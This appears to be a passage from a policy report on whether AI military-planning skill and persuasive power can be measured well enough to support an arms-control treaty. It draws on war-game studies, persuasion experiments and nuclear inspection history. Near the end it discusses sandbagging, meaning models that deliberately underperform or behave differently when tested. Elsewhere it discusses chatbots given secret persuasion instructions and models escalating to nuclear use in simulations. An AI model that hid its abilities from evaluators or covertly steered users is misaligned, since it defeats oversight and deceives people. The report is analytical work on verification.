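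Jensen and colleagues tested seven models and found that Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B recommended escalation significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models also often recommended more restraint to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. The researchers state that their questions have no objectively correct answers and that they measured preferences. A developer could make a model more cautious without making it a worse planner, so a treaty could not limit planning skill by limiting how often a model recommends escalation.

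### Three newer models in a nuclear crisis

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) came closer to measuring skill because its games had winners. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move and announced an intention. They then privately and simultaneously chose actions, which did not have to match their announcements. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each action had a numerical value, with 0 for a neutral point and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but the models saw only descriptions of the actions.

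| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Average forecast error | Games in which it reached tactical nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 85 points | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 97 points | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 149 points | 79% |

Claude won most often, with 8 of 12 games against the other models. But that result is compatible with a true win rate from about 35 to 90 percent, so the tournament cannot rank the models reliably.

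Deadlines had a more striking effect on GPT-5.2, which won 0 of 4 open-ended games and 6 of 8 games with deadlines. If deadlines made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about once in 16 tries. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios. Still, an inspector who ran only open-ended games could have concluded that GPT-5.2 was a timid and incompetent strategist, even though it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline.

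The forecasts look accurate on average but sometimes failed when they mattered most. In one game, Claude was close to total victory on the eleventh of twelve turns and mistook GPT-5.2's restraint for weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack, a larger step than Claude had forecast, and won. An average hides such errors, since a forecaster that is wrong by 50 points on nineteen turns and by 800 on the twentieth has an average error of 87.5, almost the same as Claude's.

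No model made a concession, although eight of the 30 available actions were concessions. Nuclear threats and attacks were poor bargaining tools, since opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of them. Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the simulation randomly replaced its chosen action with a more extreme one to imitate accidents.

Stronger models have since replaced all three, so the results may not describe the best AI planners as of December 2026. It is also unclear how much a win shows about skill at real military planning. A model that treats the crisis as a game has nothing to lose from a nuclear exchange, so a strategy that wins the game could be disastrous advice for a real government.

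### The missing answer key

Real wars would be the best test of a planner's skill, but there are too few. The United States and China last fought each other in Korea, more than seventy years ago. Past campaigns are poor test material because a model's training data probably includes how they ended. Even the outcome of a new war would not show whether the plan was good, since nobody can run the same war again with a different plan.

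War games fill part of the gap, but their designers have to guess how people behave in combat. Eliahu Niewood, who directs studies and analysis for the US Department of the Air Force, said on November 30 that planners do not really know how to include the fog of war, the confusion and missing information of battle. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports that Niewood hopes AI imitations of commanders will help. They would be especially useful for simulating Chinese commanders, because China has not recently fought a major regional war that American analysts could observe, but this also leaves little evidence to check the imitations against.

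A valid test would also need secret data, such as how many missiles work and how quickly units can move. No government would give a rival's inspectors this data, and if they used public estimates instead, a model might score well with plans that would fail in reality. Dumbacher notes that arms control has historically relied on tests, quantities or uses that others can observe, and a planning model on a classified network offers none of these.

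A good test might help produce the capability it was meant to limit. Pruet and colleagues conclude from recent AI history that deep learning will solve any problem where people can measure success, given enough computing power and data. If inspectors built an automatic and accurate test of war plans, a state that obtained it could use it to train a model.

### What simulations and forecasts can still show

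Defenders of simulation can answer that a partial measure is better than none. AI has played Go, poker and the video game StarCraft II better than most or all people, and has reached human level at Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayal. Testers could measure skill at these games because each has clear results, and they can do the same with a war game that has agreed rules for winning.

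Suppose two AI planners fight the same simulated campaign 200 times and swap sides halfway through. If one wins 130 times, its win rate is 65 percent, with a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points. This is good evidence that it is the better planner in that simulation. But it may have won by exploiting a mistake in the rules, such as missile defences that work too well. Testers could reduce this risk by using several simulations with different assumptions and rating highest the planners that win in all of them. The Air Force has asked industry for games in which AI agents represent every participant, which would make this many repetitions practical.

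Forecasts can be checked against what happens, though testers must wait to find out. Pruet and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI had become about as accurate as experts at forecasting world events. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the result, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

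This measure is weakest for surprise attacks, because they are rare. If 4 of 200 questions end in an attack, a forecaster that answers "2 percent" every time scores about 0.02, which looks excellent even though the forecaster never gives a warning. Testers could score the four attacks separately, but four cases are very little evidence. A correct warning can also look wrong afterwards if the threatened state prepares and the attacker gives up.

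Together, these scores could tell inspectors which project's planner had suddenly improved. They could not say how much stronger the state had become.

### Who acts on the plan

A state also gains nothing from a plan that its army cannot use. Danzig, the former navy secretary, doubts that armed forces will absorb AI quickly and compared them to a guest at a feast whose "jaw is wired shut". If an AI planner revises its orders every ten minutes but a brigade needs six hours to change direction, the brigade can follow at most one revision in 36.

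A skilled planner would write plans that a slow army can follow. Some important decisions, such as where to attack first, also need only a few people to accept them. Germany's attack through the Ardennes in 1940 shows the value of a good plan, but it also depended on tank crews and officers who could carry it out. Testing the model alone would therefore miss much of what determines the effect of its advice, and testing the whole army would require a military exercise that no rival could expect to watch in full.

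In Shenzhen in November, Trump and Xi reached an understanding that humans should take part in military decisions. The understanding concerns the last step, from advice to action. AsiaOne reported Bessent as saying that it had nothing to do with the two countries' competition in AI. Both therefore remain free to build the most capable planner they can.

A general who approves an AI's campaign plan after reading a one-page summary would apparently comply. Rivera and colleagues warned in 2024 that officials might come to carry out an AI's proposals with so little thought that the AI was effectively in charge. Even then, an inspector would find a human signature on every order.

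## Can persuasive power be measured, and would it be decisive?

A state that could persuade people far better than any human might get what it wanted from a rival without fighting. It could turn voters against an alliance, convince a minister that a threat was harmless, or talk soldiers out of obeying orders. Patell and Guest mention expertly designed influence operations as one thing the United States might do if it alone had powerful AI.

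Persuasion is easier to test than war planning because researchers can recruit thousands of people and ask their opinions before and after a conversation. The results show fairly clearly how far one conversation moves an opinion, but they are much weaker evidence of what persuasion could do to a country.

### How a persuasion experiment works

Participants first rate their agreement with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assign each person to one of two groups. One group talks with a model instructed to change their minds, and the control group usually chats with a model about something unrelated. Everyone then rates the statement again. Suppose both groups start at an average of 40, the first group ends at 52 and the control group ends at 42. The first group rose by 12 points, but the control group rose by 2 without any persuasion, so the effect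 is 10 points. Some researchers ask again weeks or months later to see how much of the effect lasts.

An average effect of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10 points, in which case only those just below the midpoint changed sides, or that a fifth of people moved by 50 and the rest did not move. The share who changed sides may therefore differ from 10 percent.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), the largest study of this kind. The average combination of model, training and instructions moved opinions by 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination would move them by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained 36 to 42 percent of the effect.

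*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports similar experiments around the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The dialogues affected candidate preference more than video advertisements usually do, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) pointed out, so a real campaign might have a different effect.

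*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that AI can also have sizable effects on political behaviour. But a model's effect on opinions may not predict its effect on actions, and a rival state would care about the actions.

### What makes a model persuasive

The most effective instruction in the 2025 British study was to supply facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for "Be as persuasive as you can". Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point on average.

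Larger models were only slightly more persuasive, with each tenfold increase in training compute adding about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points, though the researchers assumed they were the same size. OpenAI had trained them differently in the final stages. A developer would need about 160 times the compute to gain as much from size alone, at 1.6 points per tenfold increase.

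Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would persuade best. With its help, a small open model rose from about 6 points to about 9, as much as the older version of GPT-4o. A state with modest computing power could do the same, so a lead in persuasion would be hard to keep.

Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. The most persuasive combinations made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and about 30 percent of them were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average. The falsehoods do not seem to have been what persuaded people, since a model told to make things up became less accurate but no more convincing. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, add that chatbots were especially prone to inaccuracy when they supported right-wing positions.

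### Better than champion debaters

By one definition, superhuman persuasion already exists. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared commercial models with several groups of people, who could win cash prizes for persuading well. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues and researched them in advance.

| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, in points |
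|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 12.9 |

In a separate test with real money, AI raised donations to a children's charity by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, while canvassers from a firm that had run fundraising campaigns for that charity raised them by 7 pence.

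The AI seems to have won by writing more. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Volume and speed give the AI a real advantage over a human campaigner, but they don't make its arguments irresistible, and they help only if the other person keeps reading.

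The effects also faded. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Some of the AI's effect lasted, which is evidence that participants had not just told the researchers what they wanted to hear.

### From one conversation to an electorate

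Outside an experiment, people don't have to discuss the subject a chatbot is trying to persuade them about. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment in which 3,160 American voters used a general-purpose chatbot, built for the study, for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Another group used an ordinary version and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

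The researchers counted support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a yes vote. The single open conversation shifted the result by 21 percentage points in the intended direction, while eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted it by about 1 point (95 percent interval: −1.6 to 3.7).

Four in ten users of the altered chatbot never saw it mention basic income, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But low exposure explains only part of the gap. Velez and colleagues estimate that people who did receive the hidden arguments, which came as passing remarks, moved only about a fifth as far as those who had the open conversation.

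These figures make it possible to estimate the effect on a whole population:

effect on the vote = share of voters reached × change among those reached × share of the change that lasts.

In a hypothetical referendum with 50 million voters, a foreign state gets 2 percent of them, or 1 million people, to have one open conversation with its AI, and 21 percent of them change how they plan to vote. If 40 percent of those changes last until the vote a month later, the effect is 0.02 × 21 × 0.4, or about 0.17 percentage points, which is 84,000 votes. Because each vote switches sides, the gap between the sides changes by 168,000 votes, or 0.34 points.

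Suppose the state secretly controls a chatbot that 40 percent of voters use as heavily as the experiment's participants did. If hidden persuasion changes 1 percent of their votes and continues until voting day, it changes 200,000 votes and moves the gap by 0.8 points. The weaker method has the larger effect because it reaches twenty times as many people. The estimate is very uncertain. The experiment's interval includes no effect, and at the top of the interval the campaign would change 740,000 votes.

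Either campaign could decide a very close vote, but neither could overturn a 60–40 majority. Even reaching 2 percent of voters might be hard, since elections and voting came up in only about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, according to figures that Velez and colleagues cite. Hidden persuasion also carries a commercial risk, because users of the altered chatbot rated it as more biased and were less willing to keep using it, even though they did not know its instructions.

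A determined state might persuade people more effectively than the chatbot in this experiment, because Velez and colleagues gave it deliberately restrained instructions and did not train it to persuade. However, they chose an issue on which they expected opinions to move easily.

### Rivals, officials and companions

The AI faced no opposing campaign in these experiments. In a real contest, two equally persuasive AIs that reached the same voters might largely cancel each other out, and only the difference between the two sides would matter. If one side had AI and the other had elite debaters, the difference would be 4.6 points at first and much less after some months. A government could also block a foreign chatbot or expose the campaign. Labeling messages as AI-generated may not be enough, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that it does not make them less persuasive.

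A state might need to persuade only a few people. Suppose a council of seven opposes a concession four to three, so the decision would reverse if one opponent switched sides. In the 2026 experiments, 48 percent of people who opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI. If officials responded independently and at the same rate, an AI that talked to all four opponents would have a 93 percent chance of persuading at least one.

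That figure is not a credible forecast. The participants were members of the public with little at stake, whereas officials have advisers, loyalties, careers and colleagues who would argue back. The AI's lead over human persuaders was also somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue. But a state could study one minister for years and wait for the right moment, which no survey experiment reproduces. The effect on soldiers is even harder to judge, because disobeying an order is very different from giving up a small bonus.

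The largest gap in the evidence is the effect of long relationships with AI companions. If each conversation moved an opinion by 10 points and 40 percent of any shift remained after a month, the total shift from one conversation a month would level off at 10 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 17 points. With one a week, it would level off at about 52 points, enough to reverse most opinions.

Velez and colleagues saw no such build-up. The third of users with the most predicted opportunities for persuasion had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but their opinions shifted no more. However, even the top third averaged fewer than two such conversations in eight weeks. An AI companion that someone confides in every evening would have far more opportunities, and nobody can infer its effect from a few remarks about basic income.

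### The dispute over tracking persuasion

AI companies disagree about whether persuasion belongs among the most severe risks. OpenAI included it in the beta version of its safety framework but removed it in April 2025. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) now tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not meet these criteria but did not say which ones it failed. It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions.

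OpenAI still restricts the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and it investigates influence operations, according to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). Like OpenAI's limits on cyber work, these rules apply to customers and would do little to reassure a rival government.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz could find only one technical reason for removing persuasion, the requirement that harm be immediate or impossible to remedy. Mowshowitz accepts leaving out harms that society can deal with after they start, but objects that persuasion might be impossible to stop or undo by then. The definition of severe harm is at least as important for a treaty. A foreign campaign that replaced a government without killing anyone might not count as severe, even though a rival would fear exactly that.

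Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation in September 2025, reasoning that people could misuse a highly manipulative model to cause large-scale harm, including damage to democracy. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets the level at a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, where severe harm could reasonably result. The company calls this level exploratory and gives no number for "substantially". It also accepts part of OpenAI's argument, since it expects the harm to develop more slowly and society to have defences.

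The EU Code kept manipulation because European law defines systemic risk more broadly, to include harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. Damage to an election can therefore count even if nobody dies. In China, Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) also lists persuasion and manipulation as a critical risk.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) applies the company's level to Gemini 3 Pro. It concludes that the model was more manipulative than non-AI material, but not significantly more than earlier models, and that it stayed below the company's alert threshold.

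### Could a treaty use a number?

Inspectors could measure a model's persuasive effect in a laboratory quite precisely. If opinions vary with a standard deviation of 20 points after adjusting for each person's initial opinion, an experiment with 1,000 people in each group would estimate the effect with a standard error of about 0.9 points. A treaty clause could therefore require a declaration from any project whose model moves opinions by, say, 20 points or more.

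A persuasion score would depend on who took part and what they discussed. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The model was highly effective on investment choices and less so on public policy. On health, one version was worse than a set of information cards at strengthening people's existing views. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. A score from British volunteers would therefore be weak evidence of how well a model could persuade Chinese voters, and even weaker evidence of how well it could persuade Chinese generals.

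Akbulut and colleagues found that counting manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, does not reliably predict whether manipulation succeeds, although it would be cheaper than recruiting people. Explicit instructions to manipulate raised the share of replies with such tactics from about 9 to 30 percent, often without a significant difference in what participants believed or did.

A state could also make a model more persuasive after it passes the test. The 2025 British study trained its reply-picking model on about 56,000 conversations, which is a small project for a government. Tests of whether a model is willing to attempt harmful persuasion are even easier to get around. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never attempted persuasion on plainly harmful topics, but a state that controlled a model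 could train it to stop refusing.

A treaty could set a numerical threshold for persuasive effects measured in the laboratory, but no current evidence links any level of these effects to a decisive advantage. A threshold of "more persuasive than the best humans" would already cover commercial models that millions of people use.

A rule about conduct would be more practical. Velez and colleagues point out that hidden persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders could regularly ask it the same questions and look for a political shift in the answers. Rival states could test each other's public chatbots this way without entering a data centre. The tests would still miss a chatbot that behaved normally for everyone except a few chosen officials.

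## How accurate would a test have to be for a treaty to rest on it?

Any test of an AI system will sometimes miss a dangerous project and sometimes flag a harmless one. Governments that sign a treaty have to decide how many such mistakes to accept, and they can't decide that from statistics alone. The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same problem when they tried to ban nuclear tests.

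### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Seismometers could detect an underground explosion but could not always distinguish it from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some of the places where the ground had shaken. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what arms control can teach the designers of AI treaties, argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, and that no technical expert produced either one.

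The American number was originally closer to a calculation. The CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban* estimated that unidentified disturbances might lead to as many as 100 demands for inspection a year. In the early 1960s American officials usually spoke of 20 inspections. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) traces that figure to the idea of sampling 20 percent of the unidentified events on Soviet territory. Officials later treated 8 to 10 inspections as enough to deter cheating. President Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five if the two sides could agree on how the inspections would work.

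Suppose one of 100 unidentified events in a year is a secret test, and inspectors choose which events to inspect at random. They would pick the test 20 percent of the time with 20 inspections a year, 7 percent with seven and 3 percent with three. Real inspectors would have gone to the most suspicious events first, so their odds were probably better.

But choosing the right event was only one step in proving a violation. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, listed four probabilities: that instruments detect the event, that inspectors select it, that the area they search includes the test site, and that they find evidence there. The chance of proving a violation is the product of all four. In February 1963, *Memorandum from Col. Smith to Gen. Taylor, February 18* put it at 1 in 100 for five inspections a year under fairly conservative assumptions, and at 3 in 100 for six under fairly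 liberal ones. Smith doubted that the American public would find either figure convincing. Some officials answered that secret underground tests could not change the military balance. Smith replied that there was no need for inspections if that was true.

To catch a violator, an AI inspectorate would likewise have to know that a project exists, choose to test it, get access to its strongest model and draw out what the model can do. If each of these four steps succeeds 90 percent of the time, the inspectorate would catch 66 percent of violators. A better test would improve only the last step.

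The two sides in 1963 also disagreed about what to settle first. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963) reproduces a joint letter from that April in which Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told Khrushchev that the two sides had reached an impasse. Khrushchev wanted to fix the number of inspections before discussing the details, while they wanted to settle most of the details first. Khrushchev also regarded inspectors as spies, and later wrote that they would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. On July 15 he withdrew his offer of two or three inspections, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The treaty the two sides signed in August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors.

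### How nuclear inspectors set their goals

The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Its rules call for "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" but do not define either term (Cochran 2005, *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*). In 1977, after several years of work, a group of technical advisers recommended figures for what counts as a significant quantity, how long inspectors have to notice a diversion, the probability that they notice it, and the probability of a false alarm. The advisers described these figures as provisional guidelines.

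The IAEA's current safeguards glossary defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Conversion time is how long the state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a weapon. The glossary gives 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium still in used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. These estimates assume that the state has already built the plants, practised the process and made every other part of the weapon.

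An AI treaty would need a counterpart to each goal.

| Goal | Nuclear safeguards | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 8 kg of plutonium | The lowest capability at which a decisive advantage might be within reach |
| Conversion time | Days to months, depending on the material | Time from that capability to an advantage the state can use |
| Detection time | One month, three months or one year in Cochran's account | Short enough to leave rivals time to respond |
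| Detection probability | Set for each kind of diversion | Share of systems above the line that inspectors flag |
| False-alarm probability | Set in advance | Share of systems below the line that inspectors flag |

The first two rows are the hardest to fill in for AI. Physics and experience connect 8 kg of plutonium to a bomb, but nothing comparable connects a benchmark score to a decisive advantage. Cochran could check the shortest conversion time against history, because Los Alamos took nine days or less to make the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb. Nobody has turned automated research into a decisive advantage, so an AI figure can't yet be checked this way.

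Experts dispute even the nuclear figures. Cochran considers the significant quantities about eight times too large. Cochran also thinks the one-month target for detecting a diversion of plutonium metal is badly chosen, because a state needs less than a month to make the weapon parts and diplomats would need more than a month to stop it.

Some plants also cannot measure their material precisely enough. In a plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel, 0.5 to 1 percent of the plutonium passing through is unaccounted for. A small plant that handles 80 tonnes of fuel a year, with 1 percent plutonium, would have 4 to 8 kg unaccounted for, or up to one significant quantity. A plant ten times the size would have 40 to 80 kg. Someone who stole plutonium gradually could hide the loss of a bomb's worth in the measurement error, so the IAEA also relies on seals, cameras and surprise visits.

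### One hundred projects and two violators

Suppose states have declared 100 AI projects, two of which are above the treaty's line. Inspectors run a test on every project. It catches 90 percent of those above the line and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. On average, the results look like this:

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the line | 1.8 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Below the line | 4.9 | 93.1 | 98 |
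| Total | 6.7 | 93.3 | 100 |

Only 1.8 of the 6.7 alarms are real, or about 27 percent. Although the test is fairly good, most alarms are false because harmless projects far outnumber dangerous ones. The probability that the test catches both violators is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent, which leaves a 19 percent chance that at least one escapes.

Inspectors could test every flagged project a second time and act only if it fails again. If the two tests' errors are independent, about 87 percent of the remaining alarms are real, but the chance that at least one violator escapes rises to 34 percent. The errors may not be independent, though, because a harmless project that does something unusual enough to set off the first test will probably set off the second as well.

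The imaginary treaty at the start of this report requires testing projects every 60 days, or about six times a year, so this test would also produce about 29 false alarms a year. Reducing that to one a year would require lowering the false-alarm rate from 5 percent to about 0.17 percent.

A treaty can tolerate a test whose alarms are right only 27 percent of the time if the first response to an alarm is mild. If a flagged project has to admit a second team for a week, the roughly five false alarms per round are a nuisance. But if the rival responds with sabotage, nearly three-quarters of the attacks hit projects that kept the rules. A government that acts on every alarm is in effect deciding that ignoring a violator is at least 2.7 times as bad as punishing an innocent project (4.9 false alarms ÷ 1.8 true ones).

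Nuclear inspectors rarely measure every container, and the IAEA has a formula for how many to sample. If *N* is the number of items, *D* the number of defective ones and *β* the accepted chance of missing all of them, the sample size is

*n* = *N*(1 − *β*^(1/*D*)).

If two of 100 projects violate the treaty, inspectors would have to test a random sample of 69 to have no more than a 10 percent chance of missing both. Sampling works less well for AI than for nuclear material. A state that steals a little plutonium from each of several containers needs all of it for a bomb, so inspectors who find one short container have exposed the whole scheme. But each AI project above the treaty's limit is a violation on its own, so inspectors need to find both, and a sample of 69 includes both only 47 percent of the time.

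### A legal line inside the margin of error

A measurement of research speed is less clear-cut than that example, in which each project is either above the line or below it. Suppose a treaty requires a halt at an acceleration factor of 2, and inspectors get the result that METR got for Anthropic, a best estimate of 1.9 with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The interval includes 2, so at the usual standard of confidence the inspectors could not say whether the project is above or below the line. If the interval is treated as a probability distribution centred on 1.9, there is about a 40 percent chance that the true factor is above 2.

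The treaty would have to assign the burden of proof. If inspectors must prove a violation, the project may continue until the bottom of the interval passes the line at 2. For an interval of the same relative width, that happens when the best estimate reaches about 2.5. If the project must prove that it is below the line, the top of the interval has to be under 2, which requires a best estimate below about 1.4. A project with a best estimate between about 1.4 and 2.5 would be legal under the first rule and illegal under the second.

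More data would reduce only some of the error. The IAEA distinguishes random error, which shrinks when inspectors repeat a measurement, from systematic error, which does not. Four times as many independent scores would halve the random error in an acceleration factor but would not correct a wrong assumption behind the index. METR's estimate was very sensitive to such assumptions.

A treaty could avoid some of this trouble by using both rules. It might require a project to make a declaration to its rivals once inspectors can no longer rule out a factor of 2, and to halt only once they can prove it. Results in the wide band between those thresholds would then at least lead to a declaration, though a project could stay in that band for a long time.

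### Why a low score proves little

METR's estimate could be too high or too low, but capability tests mostly underestimate what a model can do. If a model solves a difficult task without having seen the answer, it has the ability. A failure shows only that the testers did not get the model to succeed with the tools, time and money they had, so a test score is a lower bound on the model's ability.

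Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR accepted the general point but thought that a much more expensive scaffold, the software that organizes a model's attempts, could plausibly make the model reliable at many software tasks of an hour or more. Its example was a scaffold that takes a vote among 1,000 answers. METR did not think this made Opus 4 dangerous, partly because such a scaffold would be impractical and costly, but a government in a race for superintelligence might accept the cost.

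Taking the majority of many answers can make a model much more accurate. If a model gives the right answer 60 percent of the time and its mistakes are independent, the majority of 101 answers is right about 98 percent of the time. The gain is usually smaller, because real mistakes are often related and voting works only on questions where answers can agree. Still, an inspectorate that runs each task five times isn't measuring what a state can do with a whole data centre.

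The gap between a model's test result and what it can do may grow over time, because a project can give the model better tools three months after the test without retraining it. Inspectors may also miss the strongest model because it is unfinished when they visit or because its owner never told them about it.

Drafters could lower the cut-off to allow for later tools that raise a model's score. If better tools have typically raised older models from 45 to 60 percent on a test, and the drafters are worried about models that score 60, they could set the cut-off at 45. This would cover more harmless projects, and the cut-off might still be too high if the next improvement in tools is larger than earlier ones.

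A model may also score low on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. It may recognize that it is being tested and behave differently, or its owner may have prepared it to do badly. Anthropic argued in 2025 that a model with goals of its own would usually gain little by hiding its ability, because people give less work to a model that seems unreliable. METR disagreed, arguing that such a model might underperform to avoid attention, or to mislead researchers about the longer trend, while it waited for a better opportunity. A state under a treaty limit has a much clearer motive, since a low score would make its model appear to comply.

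Error rates measured on honest projects do not hold for dishonest ones. Suppose both violators in the earlier example underperform on purpose, and the test catches each of them only 30 percent of the time. The chance that both escape is then 49 percent. The expected number of false alarms stays at 4.9, so only about 11 percent of alarms are real.

Nuclear inspectors deal with deception too. The IAEA's glossary lists falsified records, dummy fuel assemblies, and material that a state borrows from another site for the length of an inspection. But a state cannot make a given sample of plutonium weigh less, and inspectors can take the sample to their own laboratory. AI inspectors would have to compare the test score with other evidence. If a project runs thousands of research agents on a model whose score suggests it can't do research, inspectors would have reason to question the staff. They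 would need extensive access to the project to notice this.

### What inspectors learn along the way

Daley gives three warnings about this kind of access under a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China to declare large training runs. They also apply to capability tests.

Daley first warns that the evidence of compliance and the secrets are in the same place. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this makes arms control so rare, because a state must show enough to prove it is complying without showing so much that it becomes easier to attack. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that the problem is worst when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and industry depends on the technology. A missile silo is easy to recognize and has no civilian use, but a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the plant around it may be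 full of trade secrets.

AI data centres fall in between. They are large and visible, but inspecting how they use their chips could reveal how fast a state can mobilize computing power and which sites do military work. Stronger evidence of a model's ability may also reveal more about how to build it. In 2025 METR found Anthropic's redactions small and reasonable. A year later, when the subject was the pace of research, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

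The second warning is that better monitoring can also help a rival spy. A long series of harmless-looking reports might reveal the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments, especially if the rival combines them with satellite images and job advertisements. The rival can also store the data and analyse it years later with stronger AI, so the inspected state has to consider future inferences that it cannot predict.

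Daley's third warning is that politicians decide what counts as adequate verification. During the test-ban debate, scientists correctly pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a ban assumed that such cavities would be easy to dig and hide, while supporters stressed the difficulty and the consequences of getting caught. An AI debate could split over sandbagging in the same way, since nobody can prove that a model has done its best.

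A state that fears spying restricts access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the treaty use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which need more access and so add to the fear of spying. Daley thinks AI speeds up this cycle, because it makes stolen data more revealing and changes what inspectors have to look for.

Cryptography may let inspectors check a model while seeing less secret information. An article in Lawfare describes methods that let one party run an agreed program on its private data and prove the result to another party without showing the data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes devices on every cable into a data centre that record a short digital fingerprint of all the traffic. An auditor could later demand the data behind any fingerprint and have a secure facility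 check it. These methods might prove that an agreed test ran properly on a particular model, but not that the model was the project's strongest or that it performed as well as it could. Daley adds that nobody has yet shown such protections working across a whole inspection system against a hostile state.

### How much doubt a state can accept

Some critics think the whole attempt is hopeless. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that the same model can write a legal brief and draft a phishing campaign, with no change that an inspector could count. They expect China to cheat while American courts hold American companies to the treaty. They also argue that past arms treaties limited what the United States could learn about the weapons they covered, while an adversary that ignored the limits learned more. They would rather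 deny China chips and chipmaking equipment.

Their point about the legal brief is a good objection to rules about how people use AI, but a weaker one to a capability test, which measures what a model can do regardless of its current use. Better detection would have changed little in their main historical example, because other governments knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles and did not act. The expectation of cheating is harder to answer, because a test result is only a lower bound on what a model can do, which makes it easy for a cheat to hide capabilities.

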